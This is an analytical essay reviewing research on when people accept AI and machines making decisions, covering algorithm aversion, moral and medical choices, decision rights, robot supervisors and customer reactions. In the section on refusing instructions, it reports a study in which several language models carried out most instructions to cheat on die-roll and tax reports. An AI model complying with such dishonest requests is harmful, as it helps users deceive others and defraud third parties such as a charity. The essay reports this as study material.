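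Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, but their figures support a more cautious conclusion. At first, 70 per cent of occupations lacked support for automation. With the imagined AI, that share fell by two fifths, to 42 per cent. Of all occupations, 12 per cent were off-limits, which leaves about 30 per cent that people neither agreed to automate nor ruled out on principle. Resistance to automating these may have weakened without turning into support, or people may have been thinking of the jobs that would disappear. The imagined AI was cheaper as well as better, so its ability may not account for the whole increase in support.

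People objected much less to AI as a tool that supports human work. In the same survey, 94 to 96 per cent of respondents endorsed this use, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* A person can therefore accept a therapist using AI and still find an AI therapist repugnant.

### Moral decisions

Decisions about life, death and punishment are a hard case for the idea that acceptance depends on ability. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies in which people judged such decisions. In one scenario, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could cure him but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Participants read that either a doctor or a computer decided to operate, and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it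 was for it or the doctor to make that decision.

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant a prisoner parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery, after which the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Surgery, after which the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants preferred the human even when the machine made the same choice with the same result. They found a computer whose decision cured the child about as acceptable as a doctor whose decision led to the child's death, although these ratings come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions. However, if the operation kills only one patient in twenty, a single recovery is weak evidence that the computer decides well.

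Bigman and Gray therefore also gave participants success rates. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75 per cent success rate, only 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. But 72 per cent chose the computer when its success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75. Bigman and Gray note that Kramer and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2018.

But the advantage disappeared when participants judged only one decision-maker. Some read about a doctor and others about a computer, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 per cent. All were told that doctors average 75 per cent. The higher rate made no significant difference to how acceptable they found either one, and the doctor still received higher ratings (2.94 against 2.49). When a hospital announces a new system, people are closer to this situation than to choosing between two candidates. To benefit from a better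 record, the hospital would probably have to show the system's results next to its doctors'.

The 28 per cent who chose the less successful doctor are the most likely to have objected on principle. They accepted a 25 per cent failure rate instead of 5 per cent to keep a person in charge, unless they didn't believe the computer's figure.

Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. Participants rated machines lower than people on agency (the capacity to think and plan) and especially on experience (the capacity to feel). In most of the studies that tested this, both ratings helped explain statistically why people found machines less acceptable. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) still gives language models' perceived lack of feeling as a reason to doubt that they can change people's moral views.

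To test this explanation, Bigman and Gray gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe itself as able to feel. Its average rating for experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but participants did not find its decisions significantly more acceptable. The researchers suspect that an emotional machine unsettled participants. The change may also have been too small, since most participants evidently did not believe the computer could feel much.

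People were more willing to accept a machine that only gave advice. Of 100 people choosing who should decide on the child's surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone. So 68 were willing to involve a machine in a moral decision, but 96 wanted a person to make it.

People may sometimes judge machines more leniently than humans. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes work by Laakasuo suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey to protect a patient's autonomy. If the finding is reliable, what a decision protects can matter as much as who makes it. For example, a patient who wants to refuse treatment may care most about whether anyone, human or machine, will respect her wishes.

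### Medical decisions

People also resist medical AI partly because they fear it will neglect their unique circumstances, according to Wheeler and colleagues' summary of a 2019 study by Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge. This fear is mainly about the machine's ability, and developers could respond to it. For example, a system could ask a patient about her other illnesses and show her how each one changed its recommendation. That might not satisfy a patient who wants a person to listen to her, even if the person and the system would recommend the same drug.

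Wheeler and colleagues did not ask whether participants feared that AI would overlook what was particular to them, so their survey does not replicate this work. But participants expressed a similar concern in 16 per cent of the open answers across all nine domains, where they asked the AI to adapt to their preferences, history or situation. In physical health, participants wanted AI to do the entire task in only 10 per cent of cases. One participant would let an AI act autonomously on a health condition as long as she could review and approve any major change.

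## How do errors, control and responsibility affect acceptance?

People become less willing to hand a decision to a machine after they have watched it make mistakes, even if a person makes bigger ones. They are more willing if they can adjust the machine's answer, and some will give up money to keep a decision for themselves. In one set of experiments on responsibility, people cheated far more when they could leave the details of the cheating to a machine, but having that option did not make them more likely to use the machine.

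Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed one condition at a time and paid participants according to the results, so it is better evidence about causes than the surveys in which people imagined a machine. But some of the best-known experiments are about advice, and someone who follows a machine's advice may still refuse to let it decide.

### Watching a machine make mistakes

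Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as admissions officers for a business school. For each applicant, participants saw facts such as test scores and interview quality, then predicted what percentage of classmates the student had gone on to outperform. The researchers had also built a statistical model that made the same predictions from the same facts.

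They randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students next to the true results. Another made its own predictions for 15 students and saw the true results. A third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar. The choice covered all ten students, so choosing the model meant delegating to it.

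The model's predictions would have earned participants more than their own, but those who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly put them off relying on themselves. Four more studies varied the task, the pay and the alternative to the model:

| Study | Participants | Task | Alternative to the model | Average pay with model | Average pay with human |
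|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students' success | Own predictions | $1.78 | $1.38 |
| 2 | 206 | Students' success | Own predictions | $1.77 | $1.09 |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers by US state | Own prediction | $0.48 | $0.31 |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers by US state | Own prediction | $0.49 | $0.30 |
| 4 | 354 | Students' success | A stranger's predictions | $1.79 | $1.38 |

In the airline task, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both the model and the human perform saw the model do better. Among these participants, the drop in willingness to choose the model was not statistically significant in Study 3a, but it was in Study 3b, a larger repeat. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b because some earlier, similar studies had given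 weaker results.

Study 4 shows that pride and wanting to stay in charge do not fully explain the aversion. Participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, with no option to use their own, and those who had seen the model perform were still more likely to prefer the stranger's.

The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in a machine faster than in a person. In Study 1, participants who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, and those who had seen only the model's predictions rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own predictions did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and in themselves, but they mostly bet on themselves. Most people chose the model only if they had more confidence in it than in the human.

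It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in this model. The researchers had introduced it as sophisticated, yet its predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average, and fewer than one in five were within five percentiles of the actual result. But participants' own predictions were off by almost 27 percentiles, so their mistake was to judge themselves less strictly than the model. If the students' results were evenly spread, someone who answered "50th percentile" every time would have been off by only about 25.

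Participants also seem to have reacted differently to watching a machine make errors than to reading its success rate. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose a computer over a doctor when they read that it succeeded more often. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw each wrong prediction as it came. The experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it matters for a firm that tries out an invoice assistant alongside its clerks. The clerks will remember particular invoices the assistant got wrong, and a monthly table of error rates might give them a fairer picture.

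The aversion cost participants in Study 1 who bet on themselves about 40 cents each, and it could cost a firm more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites Sanders and Manrodt's survey of 240 firms, in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer errors. The survey does not show that the algorithms were the reason, since firms that use them may also have better data or more skilled forecasters.

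### Following advice and giving up the decision

By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their tasks included estimating numbers from something they saw and predicting how popular songs would be.

People who receive advice can move part of the way towards it. Researchers commonly measure how far they move with a simple fraction:

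weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a woman predicts that a song will reach number 40 in the charts. An algorithm's advice is number 20, and she changes her prediction to 32. She has moved 8 of the 20 places towards the advice, so she has given it a weight of 0.4. If the same advice from a person would have moved her only to 34, its weight would have been 0.3.

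She trusts the algorithm more than the human adviser, but she still gives her own first answer a weight of 0.6. If she had to choose between her own answer and the algorithm's, she might well choose her own. She would then show appreciation in an experiment on advice and aversion in an experiment on delegation, without changing her mind. The results of Logg and colleagues and of Dietvorst and colleagues therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

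One of the six experiments supports this reading. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for the algorithm's estimate was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar difference in delegation, where participants bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's predictions than when it was their own, though they caution that this compares separate experiments. Even so, the reluctance to give up one's own judgment appears in both kinds of research, so it probably applies to delegation as well as advice. The general preference for algorithmic advice does not reliably carry over to delegation, and it gives no reason to expect that people will delegate to a machine after seeing it err.

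Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This is a concern for employers, who often want software to take over decisions that experienced staff now make. However, staff sometimes have information that the software lacks. For example, a clerk who has just spoken to a supplier about its new bank account is right to ignore a fraud warning about that account.

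### Ability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a human. The paper tests this with a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants in total. The meta-analysis includes the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues.

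According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each study on how capable people would consider AI in that setting and how much the task called for personal treatment. The researchers then compared the four possible combinations. They measured preferences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average ratings of the AI and the human, expressed in standard deviations. A positive number means people preferred the AI.

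When both conditions held, *d* was 0.27. In the other settings taken together, it was −0.50. If ratings follow the usual bell curve, a *d* of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58 per cent of the time. With a *d* of −0.50, this would happen about 36 per cent of the time. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results for the four combinations after the removal of eight outliers:

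| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The pattern is clear on average, but it predicts the results of single studies poorly. Even when the machine is capable and the task is impersonal, the researchers expect 80 per cent of comparable studies to produce a *d* between −0.14 and 0.67, so some will still find a slight preference for people.

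The researchers also sorted the settings by how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involved. These ratings did not significantly predict when people would prefer AI, either together or combined with the two proposed conditions. The popular idea that people want machines for logical tasks and humans for emotional ones therefore explains the results less well than those conditions do.

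The framework can explain Dietvorst and colleagues' results if seeing the model err changed how capable people thought it was. The participants' confidence ratings fit this explanation: those who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in themselves, while those who had seen it did not. But the explanation is after the fact. The coders rated each setting, and all four groups were in the same setting, so the coders' ratings cannot explain why the groups chose differently.

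Medicine is a harder case for the second condition. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge's data on medical AI and found that people preferred the human provider only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past. When people knew that the AI had performed better, they clearly preferred it. Patients usually want personal treatment, so the framework seems to predict that they would still choose the human. Perhaps a proven advantage in ability can outweigh the wish for personal treatment, or perhaps these patients did not think their case needed it.

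For techno-empowerment, the meta-analysis has a more important limit. The researchers found a stronger preference for AI in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour, but they did not test whether it mattered if the machine gave advice or made the decision. The *d* of 0.27 therefore combines people who would listen to a machine with people who would let it decide, and the second group may be smaller.

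*From Tools to Agents* comes closer to this distinction. It pools 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people. It treats AI both as a tool and as an agent that can make decisions with some or full autonomy, though being an agent in this sense is not the same as having authority.

In another meta-analysis, covering 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) find a small average aversion to AI among consumers (*d* = −0.21). They argue that this resistance depends strongly on context, changes quickly, and often results from how researchers study it. An average over two decades of experiments may therefore be of little use for predicting how consumers would respond to a current AI agent.

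### Being allowed to adjust the result

If people avoid a machine because it makes errors, improving it may not be enough, since no forecasting model will ever be free of them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested a different remedy, which was to give people some control over the forecasts. In three studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts, and earned more if the forecasts were accurate. They were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

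Small adjustments have little effect on accuracy. In the student task, the model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average. If participants could change each prediction by up to two percentiles, the best possible adjustments would reduce the average error to about 20, and the worst would raise it to 24. A participant who accepts the model on these terms keeps very little control over the outcome.

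The finding that slight changes to the forecasts are enough suggests that people want some part in the decision, whether or not it makes much difference. If they wanted to adjust the forecasts because they expected to correct the worst errors, a small limit should disappoint them, since it would not let them turn a prediction of 90 into one of 40.

This arrangement is closer to delegation than to advice. Someone who receives advice can reject it and start again, but a participant who can adjust the algorithm's forecast by at most two percentiles has to accept most of it. If she does nothing, the forecast stands. The result is therefore good evidence about delegation, but only the kind that allows limited changes.

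An employer could use this finding well or badly. An invoice assistant might let a clerk move any payment by up to three days, which would be useful when she knows a supplier is short of cash. But an employer could also let staff make trivial adjustments just to win their consent, while the software still decides everything that matters. Staff would be more willing to accept the system, but they would have no more control than before when they seriously disagreed with it.

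### Paying to keep a decision

A person may keep a decision because she expects to make it well, or because she values making it herself. To tell these motives apart, behavioural economists have designed an experiment in which participants can hand a decision to another person.

One of two players will run a project, choosing between two versions of it and deciding how much effort to put in. More effort costs money but makes success more likely. The first player has the right to run the project and can hand that right to her partner. He commits in advance to a level of effort, which she does not see, and she names the lowest effort at which she would let him take over. Because she sets this minimum without knowing his choice, it does not depend on how hard she expects him to work.

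In an invented example, the woman can run the project herself by spending 20 euros on effort, which gives her a 50 per cent chance of success. She receives 200 euros if the project succeeds and 100 if it fails, before subtracting the 20 euros. If her partner runs it, he pays for the effort but chooses the version that suits him, so she receives only 180 euros if it succeeds.

| Who decides | Chance of success | She keeps if it succeeds | She keeps if it fails | Average |
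|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does | 50% | €180 | €80 | €130 |
| Partner, at the break-even point | 37.5% | €180 | €100 | €130 |
| Partner, at her stated minimum | 55% | €180 | €100 | €144 |

If she cared only about her average earnings, she would hand over the project whenever her partner offered more than a 37.5 per cent chance of success. If she insists on 55 per cent instead, she turns down every offer between 37.5 and 55 per cent, although each would earn her more on average. Turning down an offer of 54 per cent to keep the decision loses her about 13 euros on average.

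The 14-euro gap between 144 and 130 may reflect a dislike of risk or concern for what her partner earns, as well as what the decision is worth to her. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers therefore turn her own choices into two lotteries that keep the chances and both people's payments the same but don't mention who decides. For each lottery, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead.

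Suppose she values the first lottery at 125 euros and the second at 142. By setting her minimum at 55 per cent, she had shown that she liked the two equally when the first came with the right to decide. That right was therefore worth 17 euros to her. Her attitude to risk and her concern for the other person affect both valuations, so neither can explain the difference.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) examined why people value control over decisions for its own sake. Participants in experiments in France and Japan placed a significant value on keeping this control. The researchers considered three motives: independence from other people, power and self-reliance. In both countries, only self-reliance had a significant effect.

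The experiments were about control between people, but their results also matter for machines. If participants had mainly wanted power over someone else, or freedom from someone else's will, they might have resisted a machine less than a human partner. But a person who wants to rely on herself gives that up whether she hands the decision to a colleague or to a program. An experiment with a machine as the partner could test this directly, though it would need some changes because software does not pay for its effort and has no preferred version of the project.

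Some of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants may also have valued making their own predictions enough to give up money to do so. Those who bet on themselves in the first study gave up about 40 cents on average. A researcher who measured only accuracy would call their choice a mistake. But this motive cannot explain why people preferred a stranger's predictions to the model's, so wanting to decide for oneself must be at least partly separate from losing confidence in machines that err.

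An employer who wants staff to delegate decisions to software would need different remedies depending on why they are reluctant. Better information about the software's record could help a clerk who has lost confidence in it. But a clerk who likes making her own decisions might still want to make them even if she agrees that the software is better.

### Leaving the dishonest part to the machine

A person who hands over a decision may also feel less responsible for what follows. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether this makes people more willing to cheat. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported each result, earning one cent per point reported. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

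In the first study, 597 people either reported the results themselves or had to let a machine do it. Those who used a machine gave it instructions in one of three ways. Some wrote rules stating which number the machine should report for each possible roll. Others chose one of three sets of training examples, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high, or always six. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

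| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with exact rules | 75% |
| Through a machine, with training examples | 50% |
| Through a machine, with a goal | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable it is to cheat. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" will find it hard to ignore that she is lying, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. But honesty also fell when participants wrote exact rules, which the researchers had not expected. Handing over the report seems to have made cheating easier even for people who had to spell it out.

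The two shares are not perfectly comparable, because the choices differed. If only the dial setting furthest towards accuracy, out of seven, counted as honest, people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the observed 15. A participant who chose a middle setting may also have thought she was balancing two legitimate aims. The researchers addressed some of these concerns. They found similar results with different labels on the dial, and their main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The evidence that honesty declined is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact drop from 50 to 15 per cent.

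A second study, with 801 participants, bears more directly on acceptance because people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever way they had to give their instructions, although the researchers had predicted that more would delegate when they could instruct the machine through examples or a goal, since this would let them cheat without saying how. Those who delegated cheated about as much as the people in the first study who had to delegate.

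Being able to avoid responsibility therefore changed what people asked the machine to do, but did not detectably change whether they used it. Perhaps participants did not realize how tempting the dial would be until it was in front of them. The stakes were also very low, and someone who expects public blame for a bad decision might be more eager to hand it to a machine than someone who might earn another 25 cents.

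People also did not seem to enjoy having someone else do the work. In two later studies, participants tried the task themselves and wrote instructions for human and machine agents. Afterwards, 74 per cent in each study said they would rather do it themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it. The task was dull, so saving effort is evidently not always enough to make people want to delegate, though this was a stated preference and very little money was at stake. The result fits the evidence on self-reliance, although wanting to remain honest could also explain it.

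These findings are all about delegation, since the machine's report determined the payment. We can learn little from them about advice, because a person who asks a machine what to report and then makes the report still has to tell the lie herself.

### Refusing an instruction

People usually instruct current AI agents in ordinary language, not with a dial. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write such instructions for the die task, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, roughly the same share as among those who wrote exact rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. In a second task, participants reported earnings on which they owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machine agents to declare slightly less of this income than human agents, 82.9 per cent compared with 85.0.

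Human and machine agents differed much more in their responses than in the instructions they received. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) together carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The difference remained when the researchers gave human agents the instructions written for machines, and machines the ones written for humans. These models are now old, so current ones may refuse more or less often.

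The researchers also tried adding warnings to the instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best at the end of the user's message. Companies would find this hard to apply, because they would have to anticipate each kind of dishonesty and write a separate ban for it.

A clerk may therefore refuse a manager's request to put last month's date on an invoice, while software would comply. Even if the manager is no more dishonest with machines than with people, more of her dishonest requests will succeed with machines. A vague goal can also lead software to produce dishonest results, without a clearly dishonest request. Köbis and colleagues mention that the US Federal Trade Commission took action against the seller of a tool for writing product reviews because it turned users' general guidance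 into specific false claims.

Some people may prefer machines for this reason. In another study, participants chose agents after seeing what each had reported for earlier die rolls. They favoured dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. High acceptance of a machine therefore doesn't always mean that it makes good decisions. For example, a sales team that chooses its software by last quarter's results may be satisfied with the program that misled the most customers.

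## How do workers and customers react when a machine takes over human decisions?

The people who give a machine authority are often not the ones who live with its decisions. If a manager lets software settle complaints, customers have to accept its answers, and the clerks who used to do this have to work alongside it or find something else to do. In one study, customers disapproved when machines took over roles they regarded as human, and were more inclined to act against the firm. In laboratory experiments, many people obeyed a robot supervisor, though in some cases less readily than they obeyed a person. A few companies have returned automated tasks to their staff, and some employees took work back from robots that were doing it properly.

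### Customers and human roles

Modliński, Fortuna and Roznowski (2023), in *Human-machine trans roles conflict in the organization*, argue that managers who delegate tasks to machines rarely consider how customers will react. They use the term "human-machine trans-roles conflict" for the tension that customers perceive when a machine takes a role that people regard as human. Modliński explains that the conflict is mainly about tasks that give employees status in their organization. A hotel would probably cause little conflict by buying a machine to wash sheets, but it might cause a lot by giving a machine the concierge's job.

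Researchers had long studied conflicts over roles between people, but they had no questionnaire for conflicts between people and machines, so Modlinski and colleagues built one. They ran a survey to find out what causes the conflict, then wrote a pool of possible questions, removed the weaker ones, and tested whether the rest measured customers' reactions reliably. Researchers usually drop a question if people's answers to it are only weakly related to their answers to other questions on the same subject.

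The finished scale has nine questions covering three kinds of reaction. The cognitive part measures whether a customer thinks the machine is unsuitable for the role, the affective part measures her negative emotions about it, and the behavioural part measures whether she intends to act against the firm, for example by boycotting it. A single score would hide useful differences, since a customer might think a robot concierge inappropriate without being upset, or be upset and still book the same hotel again.

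The researchers then used the scale in an experiment. Participants judged the machine less suitable, felt more negative emotions and were more likely to intend to act against the firm when the conflict was strong than when it was weak. If all 513 people in the study had taken part in the experiment, half in each condition, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation could have been statistically significant. The result therefore shows the direction of customers' reactions, but the reactions may have been weak.

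Modliński suggests that people in a conflict apply similar mental shortcuts to machines and to humans. On this view, a customer resents the robot concierge somewhat as she might resent a person who had pushed a colleague out of a job. But she may also be angry at the hotel because she thinks it treated its human concierge badly, in which case she could be just as angry if it had replaced him with a lower-paid person.

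*Replaced by a robot* studies customers' reactions to the employer more directly. Its experiments compare robots that assist staff with robots that replace them, because firms that introduce either may struggle to convince the public that they behave ethically. Researchers could also test whether customers object to dismissals or to a robot doing a person's job by describing a new hotel that has a robot concierge and has never employed a human one. Customers who object only to dismissals should have no complaint about this robot, while those who think a person should do the job should still object.

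When a person and a robot work together, customers may also care which one is in charge. The Academy of Marketing Science's *Why Who Leads a Human–Robot Team Matters* reports that the structure of such teams mattered as much as whether a firm used robots at all. Hotel guests could therefore react differently to the same robot depending on whether it took instructions from the concierge or gave them to him.

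### From intentions to boycotts

A customer who says she would boycott a firm may never do it, because changing her bank or giving up the nearest supermarket takes more effort than saying so. She may also find that competing firms use the same software. Or she may not notice that a machine now settles complaints, whereas researchers in an experiment point out the change and immediately ask for her reaction.

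The scale therefore probably overstates how many customers a firm would lose. It could still help a firm choose between two plans. If people exaggerate about equally for both, the plan that produces more boycott intentions should also drive away more customers.

Sales records would test customers' reactions better than interviews. Suppose a chain of opticians lets software settle complaints at half of its branches. Over the next three months, visits to those branches fall from 10,000 to 9,400, while visits to the other branches fall from 10,000 to 9,700. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the software reduced visits to the affected branches by 300, or 3 per cent. That would be a more realistic estimate of the chain's losses than interviews in which 20 per cent of customers said they would leave.

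These figures would not show why customers left. Some might have been protesting, while others might have received worse answers to their complaints. The difference would matter to the chain because better software could win back customers who got worse answers, but would do little for people who think a person should handle complaints. The chain could learn more by asking former customers why they left and checking whether people who had never complained also stayed away.

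### Working for a robot

Employees can't avoid a machine as easily as customers can. To study how they might respond to a machine supervisor, researchers have put robots in charge of people doing dull tasks. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes an early experiment in which a small, childlike robot told participants to keep renaming computer files. It pressured 46 per cent of them into continuing for 80 minutes, even after they had indicated that they wanted to quit. Some argued with the robot or tried to avoid the work before giving in.

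Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, compared a robot with a human supervisor. They randomly assigned participants to work under a person or under Pepper, a humanoid robot. The participants changed the extensions of computer files, the letters after the dot in a file name. If someone seemed reluctant, for instance by pausing for more than 10 seconds, the supervisor encouraged them to continue. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* gives these results:

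| | Human supervisor | Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who obeyed | 75% | 63% |
| Average time per file | 23 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Average number of files | 355 | 224 |

The 82-second average probably exaggerates the robot's effect. The robot's group changed 37 per cent fewer files, which would mean about 36 seconds per file if both groups had worked for the same length of time. A few extremely slow people could have pulled the average up to 82. The number of files is therefore a better guide to the lost output, although some of the shortfall may come from people who stopped early.

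The difference in obedience is also less certain than the percentages suggest. An experiment would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 12 percentage points. The two experiments in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* provide some support for the difference, because participants also complied more with a human coach than with any robot coach, however large or human-like. Even so, most people who wanted to stop practising agreed to continue when a robot asked them to, and they kept working diligently. Military cadets were no more compliant than civilians, so experience of following a chain of command did not seem to make people more willing to obey a robot.

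An earlier study by some of the same Polish researchers produced a different result. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated part of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, with a robot as the authority figure telling participants to give another person electric shocks. The shocks are fake, but participants believe they are real. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them*, researchers may now use no more than ten shock buttons, up to a supposed 150 volts. Participants reacted to the robot in the same way as to a human authority.

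One possible explanation is that a robot's authority wears off during a long, boring task, since renaming hundreds of files takes much longer than pressing ten buttons. Another is that the pressure in the Milgram experiment was so effective that it left little room for a difference between a robot and a person. If nearly everyone obeys a person, a robot can't do much better, and a small experiment could detect a gap only if the robot were far less persuasive.

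A robot's presence can also improve performance. The World Economic Forum's *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (2018) describes an experiment in which 58 young adults named the ink colour of printed words, such as "green" printed in red. They did better with an unpleasant robot present than with a pleasant one. People often do better at this test under stress, so the robot may have helped by making them uncomfortable, and their improved performance is hardly evidence that they accepted it.

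In a pilot experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, a Pepper robot worked as a teaching assistant. *Robots improved student motivation and helped them perform better* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that the robot motivated people to make an extra effort on a difficult task. The researchers concluded that social robots can sometimes do this better than a human teacher. The same model slowed people down when they were changing file extensions, which suggests that the task and the robot's role matter more than the machine itself. Students who want to solve a problem may welcome encouragement that would annoy someone who just wants to finish.

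None of these robots had much power to decide. The researchers chose the task, and Pepper's job in the file experiment was to keep people working. Participants may have been obeying the university rather than the robot. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people will take instructions from a robot than about whether they will accept its judgment on something that affects them, such as their pay.

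### When does a machine's decision seem fair?

Most machine supervisors are programs without a body, and they make consequential decisions. Gladden, Fortuna and Modliński (2022), in *The Empowerment of Artificial Intelligence in Post-Digital Organizations*, trace how technology developed from a tool into a teammate and decision-maker, and ask how far it will replace human supervisors. Their examples include software that sent out engineers on Hong Kong's underground railway, and a 2019 report that Amazon automatically tracked warehouse workers' productivity and dismissed people on that basis.

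Obedience is weak evidence that workers in such jobs think the software's decisions are fair. A participant in a laboratory experiment loses little by leaving, but a warehouse worker who ignores the software may lose her job. She may stay because she accepts its decisions or because she has found no better work. To find out, her employer would have to ask her, and she would have to believe that it was safe to answer honestly.

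The wording of a survey question also affects the answer. Gladden and colleagues cite two figures published in 2019. The software company Oracle claimed in a press release that 64 per cent of people trusted a robot more than their manager, while Forbes reported that 30 per cent of workers would replace their boss with a robot. Both could be true of the same workforce, because an employee may trust a program to count her hours accurately but still want a boss who can listen to her reasons for being late.

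People can also disagree about the same decision because they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose a restaurant's software assigns weekend shifts in strict rotation. A waiter whose manager used to give the best shifts to friends may find this much fairer. A colleague with a sick child may find it less fair because she wants someone to consider her circumstances, much like the man in Modliński, Kedziora and Kedziora's study who wanted a human judge.

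The restaurant could address her complaint without taking the rota away from the software. It could let staff swap shifts, record constraints in advance, or take exceptional cases to a manager. These changes would not satisfy someone who thinks that a machine has no business telling her when to work. To find out how common that view is, the restaurant could use the same rota for everyone but tell half the staff that a manager had drawn it up. Any difference in how fair they found it would come from their beliefs about who decided. (The restaurant would have to deceive some of its employees, so a hypothetical rota in a questionnaire might be more appropriate.)

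Such a comparison would also stop an employer from mistaking complaints about a bad decision for complaints about machines. The Swedish transport workers whose schedules left no time for meals had good reason to object, whether a program or a dispatcher made the schedules.

### Taking work back from robots

While teaching a course on business process automation and meeting managers who used robotic process automation (RPA), Modliński noticed that some of them had withdrawn their robots and given the tasks back to people. Most discussions of automation assume that work moves only from people to machines. He and three colleagues named the reverse "re-manualization" and, from interviews with six employees of three companies, described four ways it happens.

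Managers may be too enthusiastic about RPA. According to industry reports that Modliński mentions, they see it mainly as a way to cut operating costs. A manager with that aim might automate a process with too many exceptions for a robot to handle. Employees may know little about the robots and fear them. The company may change its products, so that a robot programmed for the old ones is no longer suitable. The robot's code may also contain errors.

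Companies may withdraw robots because employees fear them, because the company's products change, or because managers were too enthusiastic about them. Only the first reason is clearly about whether people accept the machine. A company that withdraws a robot because its products changed has not rejected automation, and it may automate the new process later. The overenthusiastic managers at first accepted the technology too readily. A count of withdrawn robots would therefore be a poor measure of resistance.

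Re-manualization also does not always return a decision to a person. A clerk who replaces a robot that follows a fixed rule may have to follow the same rule. But she can notice an odd case and ask about it, which gives her slightly more influence over the outcome than the robot had.

The interviews also showed that some employees took over robots' tasks even though the robots were working properly. Modliński attributes this to distrust of the technology or fear of losing their jobs. The company then pays for the same work twice. For example, if a robot costs 500 euros a month and a clerk spends 20 hours a month on its tasks at 25 euros an hour, the company spends 1,000 euros instead of 500.

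Here the company has formally assigned the work to a robot, but its employees control what happens, which is the reverse of the clerk who signs every payment without reading it. A manager who relied on the official division of work would overestimate how much the company had automated and might credit the robot with the staff's results.

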